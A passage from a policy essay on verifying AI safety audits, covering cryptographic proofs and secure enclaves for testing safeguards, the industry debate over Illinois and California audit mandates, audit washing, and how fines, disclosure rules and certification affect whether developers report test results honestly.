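A test score doesn't show how the developer made the safeguard. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether the training data included the test requests. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data and its model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can then request other calculations on the same data, presumably including a count of how many test requests appear in it.

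Proving every step of training takes a lot of computation. Kaizen, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier. More recent systems handle language models, but mostly for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. VeriLoRA, one of the systems that Xia and colleagues compare, takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step for a large language model with current techniques. Their own system has "proof of training" in its full title but proves only how the finished model scores.

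These proofs also take the training data as given. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that something else, such as a trusted source, has to establish that the data are authentic. If the developer had labeled thousands of harmful requests as harmless, it could still prove that it had trained the safeguard correctly on those labels.

### What the proofs cost

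The table gives proving times from Xia and colleagues' comparison. They warn that the systems differ in hardware, security level and input length, so only large gaps in proving time are meaningful.

| System | What the developer proves | Model size (parameters) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds (0.39 per token) |
| DeepProve | A whole generated text | 124 million | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token |
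| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score on 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and that the proof took 2.36 seconds to check. At that proving speed, one GPU would need 13.5 days to prove 3,000 safeguard decisions. For a safeguard the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, another system in Xia and colleagues' comparison needs about 22 seconds per short input, or about 18 hours for all 3,000. A developer could also divide the work among many machines. These times would be acceptable for a yearly audit, but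 not for a safeguard that changes every week or a claim that needs three million trials.

The company Attestable has a system that is about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, with a model more than twice as large. If other systems reach similar speeds, computing costs will no longer be a good reason to prefer enclaves for most audits.

Memory is another constraint, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues found that a proof of fine-tuning for a 13-billion-parameter model needed more than 40 gigabytes of GPU memory but fit in 80. Wang (2026) estimates in *NanoZK* that expressing GPT-2 as a single set of equations would take more than a billion equations, and proposes proving each layer separately and linking the proofs with hashes.

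Developers can save time by proving only part of a computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that checks one path of neurons through the network instead of every operation. It takes milliseconds, while zkLLM takes minutes. However, each proof reveals the weights along the path, which developers who want to keep their weights secret may not accept.

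Enclaves are probably more practical for most audits today because they run existing test software with few changes, while a zero-knowledge proof requires rewriting the test as equations. Proofs are more useful when the developer owns the hardware, or when the public has little reason to trust the chip manufacturer or the cloud provider.

### Pilots on real hardware

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The trial used public substitutes for the secret material, with GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's test. The process took 28 minutes on a call with everyone present. The transfer, the computation and the delivery of the results took only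 71 seconds, and preparing and approving the code took the rest.

The first trial with real secrets followed two years later. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an H100 enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one test, using harmful requests that no model had ever processed, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own private requests. Google couldn't see the requests or the answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights.

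Each side normally has to approve the other's code before the enclave runs it, since that code might leak the approving side's data. But inference code can contain trade secrets. OpenMined's software therefore lets a party hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google's code didn't meet that condition. Replacing its proprietary components would have taken too much work, so nobody could inspect or restrict all of the code, and AVERI accepted this. Independent parties also couldn't reproduce every part of the enclave's software. The pilot relied on Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, to sign and verify the attestation report used to confirm that the enclave was genuine. The pilot is good evidence that two organizations can work together this way, but it gives weaker protection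 against a company that wants to cheat. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, list these limitations and plan to address them.

Research on verifying international agreements considers more determined cheats. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) predicted that minimal versions of enclave testing would be available soon, and the Gemini pilot arguably confirmed this. But they doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against governments with large resources, and thought that most verification methods needed years of research.

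Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six ways to check compliance. One uses security features in AI chips and two use devices attached to the chips, and they expect states to be able to get around all three until research makes substantial progress. The other three, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, are available sooner. A company has fewer resources than a government, so enclaves may be good enough for commercial audits well before they are good enough for treaties.

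### A valid signature on a false claim

If the safeguard misses two requests out of 3,000 and a grader relabels both as harmless, an enclave that receives the revised labels will calculate a miss rate of zero. That rate is false, even though the hashes match, the chip's signature is valid, and the enclave ran exactly the code it was supposed to run. A zero-knowledge proof based on the same labels would also be valid.

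All these methods can show that nobody has altered a record or substituted a different calculation, but they can't establish that what people put into the record was true. For example, a signature shows that a log hasn't changed since the developer signed it, but the tests in it may not have happened as described.

Computation can make some kinds of dishonesty harder, though. Graders could publish the hash of their labels before the test, and the enclave could reject any labels with a different hash. This would stop a grader from quietly relabeling the two missed requests afterward. The enclave still could not detect labels that were wrong from the start.

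A result may also be correct without showing that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier can robustly confirm that a model scores below a limit on a risk test, someone still has to show that the limit addresses the danger.

Someone with physical access to a machine can defeat its hardware attestation, so *Attestable Audit* recommends that a neutral third party host the enclaves.

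### Signatures that have to last for years

Under the retention rules in Illinois and California, audit records can matter for a decade or more, so a court in 2037 may have to decide whether to trust a signature made in 2027. If someone breaks the signature algorithm before then, they could forge a test log dated 2027, and the court couldn't tell it from a real one by its signature.

The best-known threat is quantum computers, since a large enough one could break today's common signature algorithms. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two standards for signatures designed to resist such attacks. Schnabl and colleagues used older algorithms in their prototype but noted that real systems could use quantum-resistant ones.

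A developer can re-sign its old logs with a newer algorithm, but it can't make a chip reissue an attestation for a test that ran years ago. An independent party would need to add a newer signature and a date to the attestation while the old signature is still reliable. If the developer waits too long, it will have to run the audit again, which is possible only if it still has the safeguard and the auditor still has the requests.

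## The case against mandating AI audits before standards exist

Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, even if there is still no agreed way to audit an AI company. Technology trade associations want governments to wait until there is one. Some scholars who study auditing worry instead because they expect the audits to go ahead smoothly and make unsafe systems look safe.

### The trade associations' objections

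NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, fought the Illinois bill, SB 315, until the governor signed it. Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice before a House committee in May. His testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, objected that the bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" when nobody has written such standards for the safety of frontier models and nobody certifies the auditors. Bos argued that a developer would have to hire someone of unknown competence or risk a penalty of up to $3 million. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned the governor that the audits could become "process for process's sake". One lawmaker complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful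 AI models advances*. Amendments that week clarified who could do the audits and moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

Accountants should turn down work when the criteria are too vague, and the same objection applies to AI audits mandated before standards exist. Suppose a developer promises that its safeguard "reliably" blocks harmful requests. One auditor might accept 1 miss in 100, while another allows only 1 in 1,000. Both could sign in good faith, and a reader couldn't tell which test the safeguard had passed.

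Bos also attacked a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which was in the version of the bill then before the committee. The bill didn't specify what chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. Even if it had, nobody could check such a figure by observation. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show that a model has less than a 0.1% chance of causing one in any given year. An auditor would have to rely on a chain of expert guesses. But this is a weaker argument against the audit that Illinois adopted, which mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. Bos left this argument out of the veto request sent a week later.

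Some harms are hard to define. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed a bill on companion chatbots for children partly because auditors would have to judge emotional harm and "excessively sycophantic behavior". Researchers who specialize in children and technology haven't settled such questions. The chamber also cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Companies subject to the Act have reported high costs, few available auditors and continuous audit cycles.

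In a letter against an earlier bill, the California Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that mandatory audits would guarantee a windfall for a handful of auditing companies and could expose developers' secrets to competitors, "if not foreign adversaries". Attackers would also value an auditor's file on the safeguard, because it would show which harmful requests get through. Secure enclaves and reading rooms on the company's premises reduce this risk but don't remove it, because auditors still have to learn enough to write the report.

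The associations offer alternatives. CCIA wants states to follow Virginia, which is first studying whether objective metrics exist, which methods are available, and whether a state agency could license auditors. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) prefers that companies conduct their own impact assessments. The California Chamber of Commerce would let the attorney general require an independent audit when there is credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations. That would cost far less than auditing everyone every year, but if a developer has hidden 19 failed tests, outsiders have no grounds for suspicion unless an employee speaks up.

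### Would standards follow a mandate?

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the associations' argument weak because the 2028 start leaves time to prepare and the mandate itself should encourage people to develop methods and expertise. The center also calls the Illinois audit modest because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

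Bos had anticipated the point about time. NetChoice complained that the bill contains no plan for creating standards or certifying auditors, however long companies have to wait. That is true of SB 315, but California has since passed laws that start to supply both. The associations resisted those too. BSA opposed the bill that created the auditor registry. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the other bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that a seven-member commission couldn't master standards for every industry.

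Besides delay, BSA wants international bodies to write the standards, so that companies don't face a different set in each state. It also reported that a joint committee of two such bodies, ISO and IEC, had already published more than 20 AI standards, so more work has been done than some of the letters suggest. The industry is also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 315, and so did OpenAI, which BSA listed as a member in 2025.

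American accounting had mandatory audits before it had formal auditing standards. Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public in 1933, but the accountants' professional body didn't formally adopt generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. In 1938, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented millions of dollars' worth of inventory. Its auditors hadn't looked in the warehouses because normal practice didn't require it, and the profession soon changed its rules. Practice did lead to standards, but partly through public failures like this one. Learning from such failures is tolerable when an audit misses fake inventory, but much worse when an AI audit misses a risk involving biological weapons.

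In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine audit regimes. They found that in aviation, health care and several other fields, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies and then wrote more standardized guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over work from the government. Stein and colleagues warn that private auditors may keep what they learn to themselves, and want public bodies to see that information as well. Illinois gives its agencies only a redacted report, which will limit how much the state learns from each audit.

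Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to learn which standards work is to prototype a testing regime and gather evidence. Even CCIA's preferred examples include something similar. It recommends the approaches of Connecticut and Virginia, and TechNet, another trade association, describes Connecticut's as a pilot program.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

An international standard already exists for one kind of AI auditor. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for organizations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organization. Accreditation bodies in turn examine these certifiers, which would presumably keep out unqualified ones.

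But a certificate of this kind concerns how a company manages its AI. It doesn't specify how many harmful requests a safeguard may miss or how an auditor should count them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that the standard covers the certifier's impartiality, but not whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit or whether the company could have altered the evidence. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer could therefore grade the safeguard's results with a model from the same family, and miss the same harmful requests the safeguard missed.

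California may have a pool of vetted auditors before Illinois needs them. A September 18, 2026 executive order moved up some of California's deadlines by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The criteria for the more selective tier, whose auditors must demonstrate expertise in AI risks, are now due by May 1, 2027, and the general registry should also open that year.

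Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor, and a firm that helped design a company's controls might later assess them. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent review of their work.

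Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these would probably bring it business and keep out some cheaper rivals. A-LIGN, another audit firm, acknowledges this interest in its Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which says a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The criticism is still correct, because companies are due to hire auditors by December 31, and a developer that wants an easy assessment can choose an assessor before anyone has defined what a qualified one is.

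### How many auditors would it take?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could audit a frontier developer. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) told an Illinois senator that there aren't enough, but it didn't give a number, and neither did NetChoice or CCIA.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body carrying out the critical audits itself would need hundreds of audit staff in a jurisdiction like the United States. They scaled this figure from staffing in other high-risk industries to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they call it a first, simplistic estimate. They assume that some tests would need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. If the six companies that have agreed to hire auditors under the Accord each had one model tested for the four risks on Amodei's list, that would take up to 6 × 4 × 12 = 288 people working at once. Fewer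 would be needed if each team visited several companies in turn, but the companies also release more than one model a year.

Most auditors would have to be specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly, more than 70% of the staff on auditing teams are technical specialists. Audits of governance and security are easier to staff because other industries already have them, and Stein and colleagues think a private market could supply them under public oversight. The audits in Illinois's SB 315 mostly cover governance and security, so the shortage of auditors is probably a smaller obstacle to that bill than the trade associations suggest, though it is a serious obstacle to any law that requires auditors to test models.

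AI agents could do some of the testing, but adding more of them soon stops helping if they make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom* uses a formula from survey sampling, in which n reviewers whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In research it cites, nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, 1,000 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

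### Audit washing

If specialists are scarce, early audits will tend to concentrate on policies, minutes and sign-offs. The accounting scholar Michael Power described this danger in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing through British public life. Auditors often can't examine what people care about, such as the quality of teaching, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it. Organizations then rearrange their work to suit the auditor, and the public is reassured without learning much about the teaching.

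*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies Power's idea to AI, quoting an earlier description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answers critics with a model in which the audit trail itself shapes an organization. For example, if the safeguard team had an audit due in March, its manager might move two engineers from inventing new harmful requests to documenting who approved the old ones. The auditor would find a complete file, but the safeguard would be worse than if nobody had audited it.

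Critics use the term "audit washing" for an inadequate audit that gives credibility to an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) argues that even a standard can contribute to this problem. The paper examines software that helps forensic laboratories interpret DNA evidence, and finds that people can read an auditing standard so that an audit complies without achieving what the standard's creators wanted. It also cites research on New York City's law on AI hiring tools, under which an audit can meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias.

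If a bad standard can make a weak audit respectable, then who writes the standard is a problem for the trade associations as well as for supporters of mandates. BSA favors the established international process, led by the private sector. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts, and that current approaches to auditing standards "can be actively harmful". They want dedicated standards boards instead. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that the large traditional audit firms' habits of standardization, subcontracting and tight deadlines could crush more ambitious methods and weaken the European and British laws on online platforms.

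*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses audit washing but also describes audits outside academia that led to sanctions, such as the UK Information Commissioner's fine against TikTok for improper use of children's data. However, the commissioner is a regulator that can impose fines itself, so the case is weak evidence that audits by people who can only write reports would lead to sanctions.

The best protection against audit washing is probably to let auditors run their own tests and require them to state what they didn't examine. Someone who reads past the summary is unlikely to mistake "We reviewed the company's testing procedure and did not test the safeguard" for a finding that the system is safe.

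### What waiting would fix

A delay would help most with the shortage of auditors and credentials. California's registry should open before the first Illinois audits, and the accounting profession has begun to adapt. Desai points to a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC that combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. But time alone would do little to ease even this shortage, because people learn to audit frontier developers mainly by auditing them. If every state waited for experienced auditors, there would still be few to hire when the wait ended.

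Some disagreements about method should also narrow. Auditors can agree on how to draw test requests, how many graders to use and how to count a repeated test. They can do this without a mandate, in voluntary audits or pilots, if companies give them enough access.

Confidentiality will remain a problem as long as a description of a safeguard's weaknesses is useful to an attacker. Better enclaves could reduce the number of people who see the material, but delaying the first audit wouldn't make the material less sensitive. Audit washing could even get worse with time, as companies learn what auditors look for and auditors settle into routines that suit their clients.

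Waiting also won't reveal how much risk is "unreasonable". More research could show that a safeguard misses 1 harmful request in 1,000, and perhaps how much harm follows, but somebody would still have to decide whether the public should accept that risk. A legislature can decide or delegate the decision to a regulator; otherwise, it is left to the developer.

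## Do signatures and penalties make developers' statements true?

The developer will usually be the one to state that its safeguard misses no more harmful requests than the limit allows, whoever sets that limit. Suppose a false statement lets a company release its chatbot three months early and earn an extra $50 million. A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

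McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, lists misleading statements among the failures that carry fines under Illinois's SB 315. The fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. If a developer gained $50 million from a lie and the attorney general caught every lie, a first offender would still keep at least $49 million and a repeat offender at least $47 million. Fines of this size would therefore not deter such a lie at any detection rate. If the authorities caught one lie in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it.

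The attorney general could charge several violations at once. Eighteen would bring the maximum penalty to $52 million, which is enough only if the company is certain to pay for all 18. If the chance of paying were one in ten, it would take 168 violations. One in ten may be optimistic, because after outsiders discover a lie, the attorney general must still sue and win. If outsiders discover half of all lies, the attorney general sues over half of those, and the courts reject the company's claim of good faith in 40% of the lawsuits, the company pays one time in ten.

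### What reputation and lawsuits add

A company caught lying loses trust as well as paying the fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million, the chance of exposure is one in ten, and exposure would cost the company another $499 million. The expected loss from lying is then $50 million, so lying is profitable only if it gains the company more than that. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compares California's maximum fine of $1 million with OpenAI's valuation, then $730 billion. A loss of $499 million would be about 0.07% of that valuation, so even a slight loss of trust could matter more than the fine.

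In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that American authorities had pursued for misstated accounts. They estimated that lost reputation cost the companies about 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties combined. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental rules suffered almost no loss of reputation. Investors and customers punish companies that cheat them, but are apparently much less concerned when a company's pollution harms other people.

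A false claim about a bioweapons safeguard is more like pollution, because strangers bear most of the risk and the customers still get a chatbot that works. Business customers might still leave a developer they no longer trusted, but the accounting figures are probably a poor guide to how many would.

Lawsuits could also help. A court might order the company to give up the $50 million and pay a $1 million fine. Because a company that only returns its profit is no worse off than if it had been honest, this would deter a lie only if the chance of having to pay were above 98%. If the chance were lower, deterrence would require damages or much larger penalties.

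### Why higher fines may not reduce lying

These calculations treat the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator that expects nearly every company to be honest will inspect less. The political scientist George Tsebelis analyzed the consequences in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989).

Suppose the legislature raises the fine to $200 million. A lie still earns the company $50 million if the regulator doesn't inspect, but loses it $150 million if the regulator does. An inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always exposes a lie in time to prevent harm. An undetected lie does $20 million of harm, which the regulator counts as its own loss. The table shows the company's payoff and then the regulator's, in millions of dollars.

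| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company tells the truth | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Company lies | −150, −2 | 50, −20 |

If the regulator always inspects, the company tells the truth and the inspections are a waste of money. If the regulator stops inspecting, the company starts lying and inspections become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which the regulator inspects at random, the company lies at random, and neither can gain by changing how often it does so.

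Let q be the chance that the company lies. Inspecting costs the regulator 2 whether or not the company lies, and not inspecting costs it 20q on average. These are equal when q is 10%. Let p be the chance of an inspection. Lying earns the company 50 − 200p on average and honesty earns it nothing, so the two are equal when p is 25%.

If the legislature doubles the fine to $400 million, the chance of an inspection, p, falls to 12.5%, but the chance of a lie, q, stays at 10% because the fine doesn't enter the regulator's calculation. Cutting the cost of an inspection from $2 million to $1 million would lower q to 5%. Tamper-proof test logs and expert staff could both reduce that cost. According to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), the state's attorney general is already building in-house expertise on AI.

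The result holds only if the fine is already large enough that a liar who is inspected loses money, which isn't true of Illinois's fines, and if the regulator gains nothing from a larger fine. If the regulator kept the money, or if its lawyers built careers on big cases, higher fines would lead to more inspections and fewer lies.

Tsebelis's argument also assumes that the regulator can't commit to a rate of inspection, but a yearly audit required by law is such a commitment. If those audits exposed one lie in four, raising the fine from $100 million to $250 million would make lying unprofitable. The argument therefore applies better to California, where the attorney general chooses what to investigate, than to Illinois.

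Heiko Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment where participants could steal from each other and pay to inspect each other. Harsher punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but it also reduced theft. So higher fines probably do some good, though less than the simple formula suggests if the inspection budget shrinks.

### When silence reveals bad news

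Fines may be unnecessary if customers can check whatever a developer publishes. Sanford Grossman showed this in a 1981 paper on product quality, and Paul Milgrom showed it separately that year in a paper on good and bad news.

Suppose five developers have safeguards that miss 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 harmful requests in 1,000. Each developer can publish its figure or stay silent, but can't publish a false one because customers would find out. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 3. The developers with 1 and 2 therefore gain by publishing. Customers now expect an average of 4 from the remaining three, so the developer with 3 publishes too, and then the developer with 4. Only the developer with 5 stays silent, and customers can infer its figure.

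If customers can't check the figures, the developer whose true figure is 5 can publish "1" like everyone else, and customers can no longer learn anything from the published figures. A signature backed by a penalty is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the penalty makes lying unprofitable.

Silence also reveals less when customers don't know whether a developer has a result to hide, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose half of all developers never ran the test, and their safeguards are as good on average as everyone else's. Customers then expect a miss rate of about 3.4 in 1,000 from a silent developer. Developers that tested and found a rate of 4 or 5 in 1,000 can stay silent, and customers can't distinguish them from those that never tested.

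The company with 19 failed safeguard tests benefits from the same uncertainty, since outsiders don't know it ran the tests. A rule that every developer must run a specified test and publish the result would remove this excuse for silence. Even then, readers may be too trusting. In the disclosure experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no information weren't suspicious enough, and those with bad results took advantage of this by staying silent.

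### A discount for confessing

Another approach is to fine companies less for reporting their own lies than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the economics in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If the authorities catch one lie in ten and the fine is $600 million, a liar pays $60 million on average. If the law lets a company that reports its own lie pay $59 million instead, a company that has already lied will confess. One that is still deciding whether to lie has almost as much reason as before to be honest, because $59 million is more than the $50 million it would gain by lying.

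When a company confesses, the authorities save the cost of investigating it, and users learn sooner that the safeguard is worse than the company claimed. Kaplow and Shavell also count it as a benefit that the company is sure to pay a moderate fine instead of running a small risk of a huge one.

Illinois's fines are so small that the scheme can offer companies little reason to confess. A company with a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine faces an expected fine of $100,000, so the fine for confessing would have to be lower than that. The discount must also outweigh any other costs of confessing. A company that saves $50,000 on the fine but gives private plaintiffs the evidence for a $100 million lawsuit would do better to keep quiet.

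### Executives who certify the accounts

A fine on the company may not deter an executive whose bonus depends on the launch and who may have left before the case reaches court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act addressed this in financial reporting by making chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, and one who does so willfully risks up to $5 million and 20 years.

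Shortly before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors did not react to the sworn statements. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order, and found that their shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected on the day of certification. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may learn more from a signature at a bank than from one at a retailer. The same presumably applies to signatures at AI developers. But share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors may have been wrong about the banks.

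*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that, before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies increasingly met their profit targets by manipulating accounting estimates. Afterward, they did this less, but more often changed their actual business to meet the targets, for example by cutting research spending. An AI developer could respond similarly to a signature requirement, by choosing easier test requests and then truthfully certifying the result.

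It is unclear how much of the change came from the signatures. The same act created a regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had already frightened executives.

The threat of prison also proved weaker than it looked. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had reported billions of dollars in invented profits, was the first chief executive to face charges under the act. All five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, including Weston Smith, who admitted certifying false accounts. Scrushy denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. If a developer's chief executive signs for a test log and leaves the details to others, prosecutors could also struggle to prove that the executive knew the log was false.

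### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, having people sign a form before filling it in seemed a much easier way to get honest statements. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people who did so were more honest. In what they presented as a field experiment, a car insurer asked customers for their current odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom, a difference of about 10%. Since higher mileage can mean a higher premium, the higher figures looked more honest. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their own forms.

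The original team and two new colleagues later ran five variations of the experiment with 4,559 participants and a direct replication with 1,235 more. They found no effect (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*).

In 2021, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages were spread almost evenly from 0 to 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, a pattern real driving doesn't produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021.

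After these experiments, there is no good evidence that where an executive signs affects how honest they are. But the experiments only compared two places for a signature, so they don't show that signing under threat of punishment is useless.

Tax returns offer better evidence. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied about 40,000 Danish taxpayers, a randomly chosen half of whom were audited by the tax authority. People hardly ever cheated on income that an employer or bank had also reported, but cheated substantially on income that only they reported. The same taxpayers faced the same law in both cases, so the second record explains most of the difference in cheating. A cloud provider's record of every test run might therefore do more to keep developers honest than a second executive's signature.

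### Boeing employees who approved the 737 MAX

A company's employee can also sign on behalf of the government. The FAA, for example, authorizes some Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how the FAA came to approve the aircraft in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

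In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. The investigators found that Boeing never gave the FAA the test result, and that several of the authorized employees knew about it and didn't report it.

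In 2017, Boeing discovered that a warning about disagreement between two sensors didn't work on most of the MAX fleet. An authorized employee agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the defect until after the first crash. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the investigators, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

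These employees owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and set their deadlines. An AI safety manager who signs an attestation about a safeguard a week before launch would be in much the same position. The manager would need a direct way to contact the regulator and protection from dismissal for using it.

The case also shows the limits of penalties. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and the families of the dead, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. The grounding of the fleet cost it far more. Boeing would have lost less money by being honest, but the people who made the decisions presumably didn't expect the aircraft to crash. A large penalty can't deter people who don't believe that anything will go wrong. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former Boeing pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

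### New York City's law on hiring software

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use AI software to screen job applicants to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Early compliance looked poor. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Yet the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its software substantially influences the decision, and the employer judges that for itself. A missing report could mean that the company had no such software, had decided the law didn't apply,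 or had ignored the law. This is Dye's problem in practice, because outsiders can't distinguish violators that publish nothing from companies with nothing to report.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later review by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two. When the comptroller's auditors tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

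If all 17 were real, the department had found about 6% of the violations at companies it had deliberately examined. At that rate, the expected cost of a $1,500 fine is less than $100, far cheaper than an audit. These violations were documents missing from public websites, and a hidden test log would be much harder to find.

### What AI companies did with their promises

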